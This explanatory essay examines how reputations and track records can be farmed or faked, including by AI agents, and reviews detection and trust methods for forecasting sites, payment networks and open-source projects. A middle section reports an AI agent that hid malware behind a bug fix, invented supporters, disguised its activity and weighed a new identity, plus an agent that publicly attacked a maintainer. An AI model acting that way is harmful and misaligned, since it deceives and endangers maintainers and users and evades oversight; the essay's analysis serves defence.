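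Under some conditions, a larger stake can even increase a highly reputable agent's temptation, because it reduces the future profits the agent would lose by cheating. In the slow-changing version of the model, this never makes an honest agent cheat as long as tying up the stake costs less than the fee. The researchers suggest that a stake costing more than that could defeat its purpose, but they don't analyse that case.

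Someone also has to decide when an agent has misbehaved and should lose its stake. That is easy if the agent steals a payment, but harder if it does a bad job that might have been an honest mistake. A stake could have helped against Jia Tan only if the project had demanded a large deposit from someone offering free help, which few honest volunteers would have paid.

### Honest newcomers pay for whitewashers

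Whitewashing means dropping an account with a bad record and starting again under a new one. Gatta and colleagues build on an earlier result about whitewashing from Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). Friedman and Resnick imagine a large population of strangers who repeatedly meet in random pairs and can cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

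If people trusted newcomers as much as established members, cheats could take a new name after every theft and lose nothing. Newcomers must therefore accept worse treatment until they have built a record, which Friedman and Resnick call paying their dues. Honest newcomers are treated this way too, because nobody can distinguish them from cheats who have changed their names. Friedman and Resnick prove that when names are free and people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement can produce significantly more cooperation than this one.

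The figures from the betrayal example show how large the dues can be. Suppose a cheat can steal 500, established accounts earn 100 a month, and newcomers earn nothing at first. Five months without income cost a newcomer about 490, slightly too little to deter the theft, so the dues have to last six months, which cost about 585. A hundred honest newcomers would then lose about 58,500 between them. If the deterrent works, nobody steals, so honest newcomers bear the entire cost of preventing whitewashing.

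Friedman and Resnick consider two alternatives. One is to charge everyone an entry fee. A fee of just over 500 would deter the same theft and let people trust newcomers immediately, but it would keep out anyone who expected to earn less than that. The other is a refundable stake, which costs honest people less than a fee of the same size. With a monthly discount factor of 0.99, depositing 500 and getting it back after 24 months costs about 107.

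The other option is to give each person a single free name that they can't replace. Friedman and Resnick describe how to do this with encryption, so that nobody needs to know which person has which name. Cheats could then no longer pass as newcomers, so people would have no reason to distrust real ones.

AI agents weaken the dues system because a waiting period deters only someone who has to give up something else in the meantime. A person who works unpaid for six months loses six months of other income. An operator can keep an established account earning money while new ones serve their six months, and pay only their running costs. If the operator opens one account every month, another finishes its dues each month from the seventh month onwards. The operator can then use each in turn to steal 500 and always have a replacement ready. Lengthening the dues to a year would nearly double an honest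 person's loss, but would cost the operator only the small expense of keeping twelve accounts waiting instead of six.

Names that can't be replaced would solve this only if they belonged to operators rather than agents. One operator can start any number of agents, so giving each agent one free name would not limit how many names the operator could get.

### Whose future is at stake?

The betrayal condition assumes that whoever decides whether to cheat also cares about the income that cheating would destroy. A human seller usually makes that decision and collects the income. When an AI agent does the selling, the agent may make the decision while its operator collects the income.

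If the operator makes the decision, the model applies to the operator, and the agent is just a tool.

An agent acting on its own may disregard the account's future. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an agent that treated names as disposable. In July 2026 the institute gave several AI models a difficult cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In one of the 122 runs, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Socket's *UK Cyber Test* reports that the agent hid the malware behind a legitimate bug fix. The agent researched the project's maintainers and invented people to vouch for the change. When someone publicly challenged the request, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A maintainer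 rejected the change.

Like Jia Tan, this agent combined useful code with apparently independent supporters, but it spent days on the attempt instead of years and had no track record. A track record might have helped, but one failed attempt isn't enough evidence to tell.

AISI concludes that the agent did all this to complete its task and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Such an agent has reason to keep an account only while it helps with the task. It would treat the loss of a good reputation much as the modelled agent that gives no weight to the future does, and a stake of 8% would not deter it.

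This was one sustained episode under unusual conditions. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI is unsure how far the agent believed it was dealing with real people. An agent working for a business and instructed to protect the firm's reputation could behave quite differently.

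Later agents in the test found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. One agent may therefore damage an account's reputation, and another may have to work under it. An operator can also replace the model behind a well-regarded account overnight, and the new model inherits the ratings that the old one earned.

A stake paid with the operator's money gives the operator a reason to supervise the agent, even if the agent doesn't care about losing the stake. However, the institute didn't want its agents to attack anyone, and its monitoring caught the behaviour only after it had started. Penalising operators encourages them to be careful, but it doesn't teach them how to control their agents.

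Another approach is to limit what a trusted account can do alone. In the model with a discount factor of 0.9, reputable agents do better by stealing because they can take 70% of the money they handle. If they could take only 50%, honesty would be the better choice at every level of reputation, even without a stake. The share would have to fall to about 11% to make honesty the better choice for an agent that ignores the future.

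Once trusted, Jia Tan could assemble an XZ Utils release alone, from files that weren't all in the public code. Arch Linux, another version of Linux, switched to building XZ from the public code on the day Freund reported the backdoor. Przymus and Durieux also recommend making builds that outsiders can reproduce and compare with the official release, and sharing control of critical projects among several parties.

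Another project nearly stopped the attack without knowing about it. The login program loaded the XZ library through a component called systemd. On 5 March 2024, systemd's developers accepted a change that stopped it from loading the library automatically. They wanted systemd to rely on less outside code. Cox thinks that the change, once it reached users, would have defeated the attack, and that the attacker may have hurried because the change was coming.

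## Detecting farmed credibility

A platform can look for farmed credibility in an account's record, its links to other accounts, and the text it produces. Each check catches some farming methods and misses others.

### Unusual choices of question

A platform can look for accounts that build their scores on easy questions by comparing the questions they answered with the ones they skipped. If 20% of a site's open questions are near-certain, someone who picks fifty without regard to difficulty will get about ten near-certain ones, give or take three. An account that has answered forty has far too many for chance to explain.

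The platform needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the outcome. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a study of AI forecasting systems, averages all the systems' forecasts on a question and calculates the entropy of the result, which is 1 for a forecast of 50% and about 0.08 for 99%. The study uses this measure of uncertainty to sort questions into easy, medium and hard, and reports each system's score within each group, both raw and after subtracting the average score on the same question. A bot that answered only near-certain questions would have an excellent raw score in the easy group, an adjusted score of about zero, and no score in the hard group. A client with a hard question could then see that the bot had no track record on hard questions.

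An odd mix of questions doesn't show why someone chose them. Somebody who forecasts only whether scheduled rocket launches will go ahead may simply be interested in rockets. The check also can't cover forecasts that an account made but never submitted.

### Forecasts that follow the crowd

Copying is easier to suspect than to prove. The usual check counts how many of an account's forecasts fall within half a percentage point of the market price. Bastani and colleagues report that GPT-4.5, which had the market price in its prompt, typically gave forecasts half a point away from it. When Dominus applied the check to leading ForecastBench entries in August 2026, the highest match rate was 67%, for an anonymous entrant called red-lizard.

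About half of the benchmark's market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%. Independent forecasters will often match the market on these, since a price of 1% leaves little room to disagree. Matches on questions priced between 20% and 80% are stronger evidence of copying. Match rates also rise steeply as the threshold for counting a match widens.

Timing can also help show where a forecast came from. ForecastBench showed entrants a price that was ten days old by the time their forecasts were due. If the price moved a lot in those ten days, a forecast that matches the old price probably came from the prompt. One that matches the new price could come from looking up the live price or from reading the same news as the traders.

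An experiment is more reliable. ForecastBench gives its own baseline models identical questions with and without the market price, and they did better with it in 29 of 30 runs. This shows that those models rely on the price, but ForecastBench doesn't test outside entrants this way. Good Judgment complained in July 2026 that nobody had explored whether the top systems forecast independently or merely aggregate market prices.

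People followed the crowd for the sake of their reputations long before AI did. *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?* (2009) describes economic models in which a financial analyst who wants to look competent does better by repeating other analysts' forecasts than by using private information. About 10% of real analysts instead moved away from the consensus, which at least gets an analyst noticed.

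*Experts' earning forecasts* measured this herding by dividing the size of analysts' errors by the spread between their forecasts. The ratio should be about 1 for analysts who worked independently from ambiguous information. It was about 7 in the European Union and about 10 for companies in the American S&P index, so the forecasts were much closer to each other than to actual earnings. A ratio this high suggests that thirty forecasts may reflect only a few independent opinions, but it can't show who copied whom.

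### Errors in common

When AI agents' accounts keep making the same mistakes, that is only weak evidence that they share an operator, because many honest operators use the same few models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. In one case, models from two companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. If two accounts on a forecasting site matched this closely, an investigator might well ban both.

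Forecasts show the same pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 settled Metaculus questions to three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, but the correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed the questions most suspected of this.

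Spiro's way of measuring errors also inflates the correlation. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so any two forecasters' errors on a question include the same outcome. Suppose every question has a 50% chance of resolving yes, and two unconnected forecasters each misjudge that probability by about 10 percentage points, in unrelated directions. The shared outcomes contribute 0.25 to the variance of each forecaster's errors and the misjudgements only 0.01, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.26, or 0.96. Subtracting the crowd's forecast instead of the outcome would leave only each forecaster's difference from the crowd.

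*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that differences in question difficulty can also mislead an investigator. If two unrelated models each answer 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly, on a test with equal numbers of both, each is right 70% of the time overall. An investigator who ignores difficulty would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 58% of the questions, but they will match on 66%.

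Some newer models still make similar forecasts. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions, while Grok 4 and a specially trained open model differed more. All five used the same research procedure, which may have made their forecasts more similar.

The number of possible pairs makes detection harder. Suppose 2,000 accounts on a site run the same popular model, and one operator owns fifty of them. These accounts form about two million pairs, nearly all with similar errors, but only 1,225 of those pairs belong to the operator. If an investigator randomly picks a pair with similar errors, the chance that both accounts have the same operator is about 1 in 1,600.

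Shared errors are useful evidence of a common operator when the investigator knows which model each account runs and looks for mistakes that other users of that model don't make. For example, two accounts that misread the same obscure table on the same afternoon are worth investigating. An operator who runs a different model behind each account would leave few shared errors of this kind.

### A thousand accounts behind one thin link

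The ERC-8004 and GitHub studies looked for suspicious links between accounts, such as a shared funder or the same set of starred projects. Another method starts from the person reading the record and works outwards through people they have reason to trust, so it doesn't require identifying which accounts are fake.

Maya is considering a translation agent called Lingo, which she has never used. She has paid a proofreader $10 and a designer $5, and was happy with both. The proofreader has paid Lingo $6, and the designer has paid it $8. Lingo's rating for Maya is the maximum flow from her to Lingo, which is the most that could run between them if each payment were a pipe as wide as the amount paid. Each route can carry only as much as its narrower pipe, so 6 can flow through the proofreader and 5 through the designer, giving Lingo a rating of 11.

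Another agent, Verba, belongs to someone with a thousand accounts. The owner has used each account to pay Verba $1,000, and has kept the money. Verba would look far more successful than Lingo on a site that counted customers or added up sales. But the only link between Maya's contacts and these accounts is $3 that the designer once paid one of them for a font. Every path from Maya to Verba runs through that link, so Verba's rating for Maya is 3, the same as it would be if the owner had only one account.

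A cut is a set of links whose removal would separate Maya from Verba. The maximum flow always equals the total width of the narrowest cut, which here is the single $3 link. Verba's owner can invent any amount of business among the accounts behind that link, but the rating won't rise until honest people pay those accounts more.

### Anduin

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to real payments between agents. It used 157 days of data from x402, a system that lets agents pay for online services automatically. The data covered 66 million payments worth $6.1 million in total, with a median payment of one cent.

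Anduin starts with the sellers a buyer already uses, finds their other customers, and looks at who else those customers pay. Each customer's influence is limited by how much they have spent with the sellers they share with the buyer. Fake customers count only if they pay real money to real sellers. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker's rating cannot exceed the total of these payments, however many accounts the attacker splits them among.

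Plain maximum flow was too strict. No rating could exceed what the buyer had already spent, so candidates were tied for 78% of buyers. The version that worked best amplifies the buyer's own payments in the calculation according to how many fellow customers have paid the candidate. Suppose a buyer has paid a seller $4. One fellow customer has paid $8 to that seller and $8 to the candidate, and another has paid $1 to each. Plain maximum flow gives the candidate a rating of 4. The amplified version doubles the buyer's $4, because two fellow customers have paid the candidate, and gives a rating of 8.

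The researchers tested the ratings on 813 buyers who went on to pay an unfamiliar seller within 30 days. Anduin put the chosen seller at the top of the list for about 23% of these buyers, and the lists averaged 381 candidates. The usual similarity method, which counts how many fellow customers have paid each candidate, did equally well. Ranking sellers by their number of customers put the chosen seller first for only 3.7% of buyers.

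The two accurate methods differ in how much it costs to manipulate them. Ramji and colleagues calculated the cheapest way to put an invented seller at the top of every targeted buyer's list:

| Buyers targeted | Their spending over 90 days | Cost under the similarity method | Cost under Anduin | Anduin's cost as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The largest one | $12,612 | $1.86 | $291 | 2.3% |
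| The largest 79 | $37,566 | $53 | $5,490 | 14.6% |
| All 813 | $41,331 | $358 | $8,259 | 20% |

Manipulating all 813 lists costs about 23 times as much under Anduin. But a thief would probably target the largest buyer, who accounts for almost a third of the spending and costs $291 to reach. A seller who only wants a place in everyone's top 25 needs $554, compared with $50 under the similarity method.

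The attackers were simulated, and nobody has tried to defeat Anduin in a working market. The cost figures also count every payment to a real seller as wasted, but an operator whose agents need those sellers' services anyway could build up part of the rating at no extra cost. The 813 buyers are unusually active, since only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day sample bought anything in the following month. Ramji and colleagues did this work at Circle, the payments company behind USDC, the digital dollar used for most x402 payments, so Circle could benefit if ratings came to depend on such payments.

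Counting the days on which a buyer paid a seller, instead of the dollars paid, improved Anduin's accuracy slightly, to 25.5%. It would also make an attacker wait, which is a burden for a person in a hurry, but a script can make one small payment a day for months.

### AgentValve

AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, uses the same principle to limit losses. Agents extend a limited amount of trust to one another, and a payment goes through only if a route from buyer to seller has enough unused trust. The payment ties up that trust until the buyer reports on the result. A good report frees the trust and adds a direct link from buyer to seller, with trust equal to the payment, while a bad report destroys the trust the payment used.

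AgentValve guarantees that honest agents never have more money at risk with dishonest agents than the total trust they extend to them. If two honest agents each extend 10 to an attacker's accounts, at most 20 is at risk. This limit held in tests with up to 10,000 invented accounts. When the number of good ratings instead determined how much agents could spend, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of accounts.

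The guarantee applies to each moment separately, so losses can still add up over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the reporting deadline, the system frees the trust and the thief can use it again. Checking a typical payment on Ethereum would cost between $0.04 and $0.21, which is hard to justify when the median payment on x402 is one cent.

An agent with a single overall score can also earn trust on one topic and abuse it on another, as Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*. They propose a separate score for each topic, but have tested this only in simulations. Maya's satisfaction with an agent's translation would then not affect its score for investment advice. But dividing the network by topic leaves fewer links in each part, and the links are already scarce.

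### Newcomers without connections

Neither system can distinguish an honest newcomer from a farmed account with no link to anyone. Anduin can't rate a seller until at least one of the buyer's fellow customers has paid that seller, and it can't recommend anything to a buyer with no history. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from lists that people have vetted. Their test left out sellers with fewer than two customers, so it doesn't show how Anduin would treat most newcomers.

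AgentValve lets a new seller pay a non-refundable fee and receive an equal amount of trust from an account that everyone has agreed to trust. A $50 fee buys $50 of trust whether or not the seller is honest, and splitting the fee among many accounts doesn't buy more. The fee works like the dues that honest newcomers pay to deter whitewashers, except that an agent can't avoid the cost by waiting.

Agents that have already joined can also be unable to trade with each other. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 agents from real Ethereum payments and tried to route 100 payments through it. Every buyer had some connection to the seller, but in 44 cases the links had too little capacity to carry the payment by any route. In a denser artificial network, nearly all payments went through. These systems may therefore work less well in young markets, where farming is easiest.

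Marketplaces could give small jobs to newcomers who have no connections yet. This would let honest sellers get started while limiting what a dishonest seller could steal to the price of a small job.

### Recognising text that a model wrote

Text detectors estimate whether a model wrote something. They don't help on a platform for AI agents, because models write the honest agents' posts too. They are more useful where accounts claim to be people, as on review sites.

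Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 published abstracts and AI-written versions of them. They then put the texts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors.

| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
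| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Abstracts from 2023–25 that a model had polished | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New abstracts that a model wrote from the 2023–25 articles | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All AI versions from 2023–25 after humanizing | 3.4% | 3.9% |

Neither detector flagged any of the 306 older abstracts, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1%, and both caught most of the abstracts a model had written from scratch. But the humanizer defeated both detectors, so an author who openly used AI to polish a paragraph was much more likely to be flagged than one who set out to deceive. The polishing went beyond correcting grammar, because the researchers told the model to improve the prose and make at least some changes.

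Some of the recent originals may contain AI text, so the flags on them aren't necessarily mistakes. But Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent theology abstracts and 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts, so a platform that applied one threshold to everybody would burden some communities far more than others.

The study used only one of many humanizers. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) describes monthly leaderboards of 11 to 14 humanizers. It also reports a test of five detectors, mostly older or experimental, on text that current models had rewritten. Only one scored above 0.8 for telling this text from human writing, where guessing scores 0.5. Humanizers can introduce errors by changing a number, dropping a name or rewording a quotation, so checking whether a post is true may be more productive than checking who wrote it.

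Low error rates on single texts can also add up. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero rarely flagged university application essays written before ChatGPT was released. They wrongly flagged whole applications more often, since most applicants submit several essays and each is another chance for a mistake. The same problem applies to accounts, which can have hundreds of posts. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human posts at random, an honest person with 100 posts has a 63% chance of at least one flag. A platform should look at the share of an account's posts that the detector flags, and ignore a single flag.

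An account's behaviour can reveal that it is automated even when its text doesn't. Kai Gritun, for example, worked on GitHub at a pace few people could sustain. A slower agent would be harder to spot. Even when a platform detects automation, that alone doesn't show that the account is farming credibility, since every entrant in Metaculus' bot tournaments is automated by design.

### One flagged account in six

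When farming is rare, even an accurate detector flags mostly honest accounts. Suppose 100 of a platform's 10,000 accounts are farmed, and a detector catches 95% of the farmed accounts but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 95 farmed accounts and 495 honest ones, so only 95 of the 590 flagged accounts, about 16%, are farmed.

If the platform banned all 590 accounts automatically, it would remove more than five honest accounts for each farmed one. The bans would also harm honest forecasters more, because they would lose records that took years to build, while an operator with fifty accounts would lose some of them and open more.

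If half of all accounts were farmed, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A platform therefore needs to know roughly how common farming is, as well as the detector's error rates, to judge how reliable its flags are. It can estimate this by thoroughly investigating a random sample of accounts, including some that the detector didn't flag.

For 95% of flags to be correct when only 1% of accounts are farmed, the detector could flag at most five of the 9,900 honest accounts, an error rate of 0.05%. It's usually easier to add a second check. If an unrelated check has the same error rates and the platform acts only on accounts that both checks flag, it will act on about 90 farmed accounts and 25 honest ones, so about 78% of them will be farmed. This works only if the checks are unrelated, and two text detectors may not be, because the same writing style can mislead both. Karr and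 colleagues found that long words and academic vocabulary were associated with higher scores on both Pangram and GPTZero. Combining a text detector with an analysis of payments would work better.

Roughly a quarter of flagged accounts would still be innocent, so anyone flagged needs a way to appeal before losing anything permanently. In the meantime, the platform can delay prize money, give the account's ratings less weight, or limit the size of the jobs the account can accept. These measures do little harm to an honest participant if they end quickly.

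Appeals need evidence other than the detector's score. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation of the work. A forecaster could answer a new set of questions, and a bot's operator could let staff run its code. A well-written complaint shouldn't be enough, because an operator's agents can write fifty in a few minutes. If each review takes half an hour, the 590 cases would take 295 hours, or about three hours for each farmed account. Small platforms may not have the staff time for that, and might do better to flag fewer accounts.

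### Honest so far

All these checks look for something false or unusual that has already happened. An agent that does good work under one name, forecasts independently and serves real customers will pass them, even if its operator plans to cheat later. An honest agent could have exactly the same record, links and text, so analyzing that evidence can't tell them apart.

The proof behind Anduin doesn't cover a seller that works honestly before betraying its customers. It assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's seller, because such a payment would reflect genuine service. A seller that starts out honest has many such payments, and the rating it gets from them doesn't depend on what it spent on manipulation.

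AgentValve can't recognise such an agent either, but it limits how much the agent can take at once. If 500 customers have each paid the agent $10 and reported that they were satisfied, they now trust it with a total of $5,000, so it could accept another $5,000 in orders and deliver nothing.

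## What farming costs the institutions that rely on records

Suppose that 20 of the 100 programmers on a hiring site are competent, and that a competent programmer's work is worth $1,000 to a client while the others' work is worth nothing. All 20 competent programmers have good records, and so do eight of the others, through luck. About 71% of the programmers with good records are competent, so clients will pay up to about $714 to hire one.

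Now suppose farming raises the number of undeserved good records from eight to 40. Only 20 of the 60 people with good records are able, and clients who don't know this keep paying $714 for work worth $333 on average. Once they find out, they offer everyone with a good record $333. Clients then stop losing money, but each able programmer earns $381 less per job, even though their own records haven't changed.

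### Ninety seconds of writing

Something similar has happened to job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, where clients post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They used a language model to score each letter from 0 to 18, mainly on how well it fitted the job.

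Before ChatGPT, freelancers spent an average of about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the letter. Even this small effort was informative, because those who spent longer wrote better-tailored letters and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Raising a letter's score by one standard deviation, a typical difference between letters, improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $25.67, when the average bid was about $149.

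In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes the letter in one click. Letters written with it averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for letters from before ChatGPT. By spring and summer 2024, a higher score no longer predicted a good result, although the time a freelancer spent on the application still did. Clients now valued an extra standard deviation in score at $14.85. It should have been worth nothing, so some clients were probably still trusting the score.

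Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on who gets hired by modeling the market before ChatGPT and then removing cover letters. In the model without them, the most able fifth of freelancers won jobs 19% less often, and the least able fifth won them 14% more often. Able freelancers with high costs did worst, because they could no longer justify their prices. Clients were about as well off as before, since they got worse work but paid roughly 5% less.

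These figures come from a simulation in which letters become completely useless and nothing else changes. The researchers also inferred ability from the effort freelancers put into their letters rather than by testing their code. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied actual outcomes on the same site in the five months after the tool's launch and found no change in overall hiring or wages. But the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the client fell by 52%, and by more among experienced clients.

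Clients relied more on reputation instead. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between reputation and replies rose by 22%. In Galdin and Silbert's data, one standard deviation of reputation score was worth $27.96 to clients before ChatGPT and $46.24 in 2024. Reputation helped predict five-star results, but reputation and other visible characteristics, such as country, together explained only about 3% of the differences in the kind of ability that letters used to reveal. The change therefore makes it harder for able newcomers to get hired and makes a farmed reputation more valuable.

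Letters and track records are both informative only if weaker candidates find good ones harder to produce. A letter was useful mainly as evidence that its author had taken some trouble, and it lost that value once applicants could generate one with a button. But a correct forecast on a question that someone else chose is still correct, however little effort it took. Galdin and Silbert's result is therefore a better guide to records of activity, such as the number of reviews or accepted code changes, than to records of settled outcomes.

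### More reports than volunteers can read

Clients can pay less for work that has become harder to judge, but open-source volunteers still have to read the contributions they receive. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* said in February 2026 that contributions had become easier to create but no easier to review. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests, or proposed code changes, in January 2023 and over 90 million in June 2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*.

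Security reports have increased too. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week. Some projects now get hundreds at once, and each report can take two to eight hours to review. A hundred reports would take one person five to twenty working weeks.

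GitHub believes that most of these contributors act in good faith, though some want visibility or a better CV. A volunteer usually has to review the work before finding out which kind of contributor sent it.

The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, had to deal first with bad security reports and then with good ones. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate. The project stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), the junk had gone, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities.

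Even with that improvement, the work increased. If 100 reports arrived over some period in 2025, fewer than five were real vulnerabilities and at least 95 were not. With reports arriving twice as fast and 15% confirmed, a period of the same length would bring 30 real vulnerabilities and 170 other reports, though many of those 170 identify ordinary bugs.

Ending the payments probably wasn't the main reason the reports improved. More than 25 other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend, which suggests that the tools improved. In May, Stenberg wrote that curl was getting more than one report a day and that his wife had become worried about his working hours. The project then accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August. Stenberg says low-quality AI reports had practically disappeared by then and the volume of good ones was the harder problem,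 although Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026) blamed the low-quality reports for the closure.

### Closing the door a little

Since February, projects on GitHub have been able to turn off pull requests or restrict them to existing collaborators. In June, GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) announced a cap on how many pull requests such users can have open in one project at a time. Maintainers can exempt people they trust, and an agent's pull requests count towards its user's limit.

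The cap makes contributors choose their best work, and maintainers at AutoGPT and Homebrew have praised it. It would have done little to stop Kai Gritun, which opened about one pull request per project. GitHub acknowledges this gap and is considering limits across projects. It also plans to exempt some contributors from the cap automatically, such as those with an old account or an earlier accepted change in the same project. Operators could farm both of these qualifications by letting accounts age and getting one small fix accepted.

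Vouch, a system by the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, instead requires a trusted maintainer to vouch for each contributor. Like network-based ratings, it keeps out unknown accounts, including those of honest newcomers. It wouldn't have kept Jia Tan out of XZ Utils, because by then the maintainer had good reason to vouch for a helpful contributor.

### Exclude agents, or judge the work?

Some projects reject all AI-written code. Findy Network's *Autonomous LLMs Compromise Open Source Trust*, a maintainer's post from December 2025, lists Gentoo, NetBSD, QEMU and Cloud Hypervisor among them and cites copyright as one of their concerns. The post accepts AI as an assistant and objects only to agents that submit code nobody understands. Peer review used to work partly because a bad patch embarrassed its author, but an operator with a disposable account has no reputation to protect. The maintainer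 describes a contributor who used AI to write an excellent bug report and then proposed about 300 lines of code to fix a bug that only required adding one missing argument to a single line.

A ban on AI contributions is easiest to enforce against people who admit to using AI. When the Python project Matplotlib rejected an agent's contribution under its rules, the agent reportedly published a post attacking the maintainer and apologised the next day. The project might not have rejected the contribution if the agent had posed as a person.

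The case for admitting agents is that accurate forecasts and sound code are useful whoever makes them. The best AI forecasters are now close to professionals in accuracy, so a site that excluded them would lose good forecasts. Stenberg similarly argues that if a project ignores a real vulnerability because AI found it, its users remain exposed.

AutoGPT, an open-source project for building AI agents, gets many of its pull requests from agents. Nicholas Tindle, one of its engineers, calls this "somebody else paying for your compute" in GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* AutoGPT blocks changes without enough automated tests, and its instructions lead agents to run their code before submitting it. Its maintainers now almost never receive broken code, but they do receive working code that doesn't fit their plans, and they would have to maintain anything they accepted.

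Tests can confirm that code does what it should and still miss that it also does something harmful. Judging the work would not have exposed Jia Tan either, because the early patches were sound.

A third position is to admit agents only if a person is answerable for them. AutoGPT also does this to some extent. Contributors must sign a licence agreement through a browser login that is currently difficult for agents, and AutoGPT closes the request if nobody has signed after a week. For now this means a person has to be involved, but agents are getting better at using browsers, and a signature from a disposable account doesn't identify anybody.

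It seems right to judge a forecast or a small fix by the work itself, because events will show whether the forecast was correct and a reviewer can read the fix. But the risk of giving someone permission to change a project's code directly depends on what they do later, so the project has good reason to want a named operator who would lose something by abusing that permission.

### Proving that an account has one owner

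The most direct way to tie an account to its owner is to check an identity document. If a platform does this before any account starts building a record, an operator can't easily keep the luckiest of fifty accounts, use dummies to lower the average, or start again after a bad result. People can still choose easy questions, hedge or copy the crowd. They can also work honestly for a while and then steal, though the victims would know whom to sue.

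Identity checks expose a lot of personal information. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a study which found that, in American states that require websites to check visitors' ages, one company serves more than 60% of the sites that run these checks. The company often collects face photographs, identity documents and the name of the site a person is visiting. Identity checks also exclude people without documents and may deter those who criticise an oppressive government.

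*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to prove they are human without revealing who they are. It draws on decades of work on anonymous credentials. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person and gives them at most one credential. When the person joins a website, their device uses the credential to produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The site sees a pseudonym that stays the same on every visit, but nobody can connect it to the person's pseudonyms on other sites, even if the sites and the issuer share their data.

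A forecasting site could use this to limit each person to one account, and a ban would last because the person couldn't get a second pseudonym there. This is close to the single free name that Friedman and Resnick suggested in 2001. It would stop the same kinds of farming as an identity check with much less loss of privacy, but it has some gaps. If a site accepts credentials from three issuers, one person may be able to open three accounts. Someone banned from one marketplace can also join another with a clean record, because the privacy protection prevents the two marketplaces from matching their records.

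The credential shows that a person is responsible for the account, but not that the person does the work. Porcelli's design deliberately lets people delegate to a program, and a site couldn't tell whether the person or the program was acting.

Adler and colleagues also warn that credentials could exclude people who can't get them, discourage free expression if people doubt their privacy, and give issuers too much power. In Porcelli's design, for example, a government could stop someone from getting new proofs by revoking their identity data.

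These systems are only partly available. World, a company that scans irises to check that each user is a different person, says it has verified about 18 million people. European Union countries must offer residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and Porcelli proposes using it to get anonymous proofs of personhood. But the current wallet design lets users delete a pseudonym and create another, so it can't yet enforce a limit per person.

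### Borrowed credentials

People can also lend or sell their credentials. Idena, an earlier system, verified its members by having them all take a test at the same time, and some then rented their access to others. An operator who wanted fifty accounts would need fifty willing people. If each charged $20, the accounts would cost $1,000, while opening fifty ordinary accounts might cost almost nothing.

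Porcelli notes that if a site allows each person only one account, people who rent out their credential can't have their own account there. That would deter an active forecaster, but most people have never wanted an account on a forecasting site, so they would lose nothing they value.

A site could periodically check that the credential's owner is still present. World has a face check that runs on the user's phone. *BioBind* (2026) also describes draft specifications for a version that compares faces on a protected remote server and ties the result to the credential. Repeated checks would make it harder to sell an account outright, because the seller would have to come back for each one. An owner who lends out an account could still pass if they were willing to do a face check once a month, and honest users would have to go through the same checks.

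### Identifiers for agents

Agents can carry their own identifiers. Web Bot Auth, a standard under development, lets a program sign its requests to a website with a cryptographic key, and a public directory shows which operator owns the key. Other researchers have proposed extending existing login systems so that an agent can prove who authorised it and what it may do.

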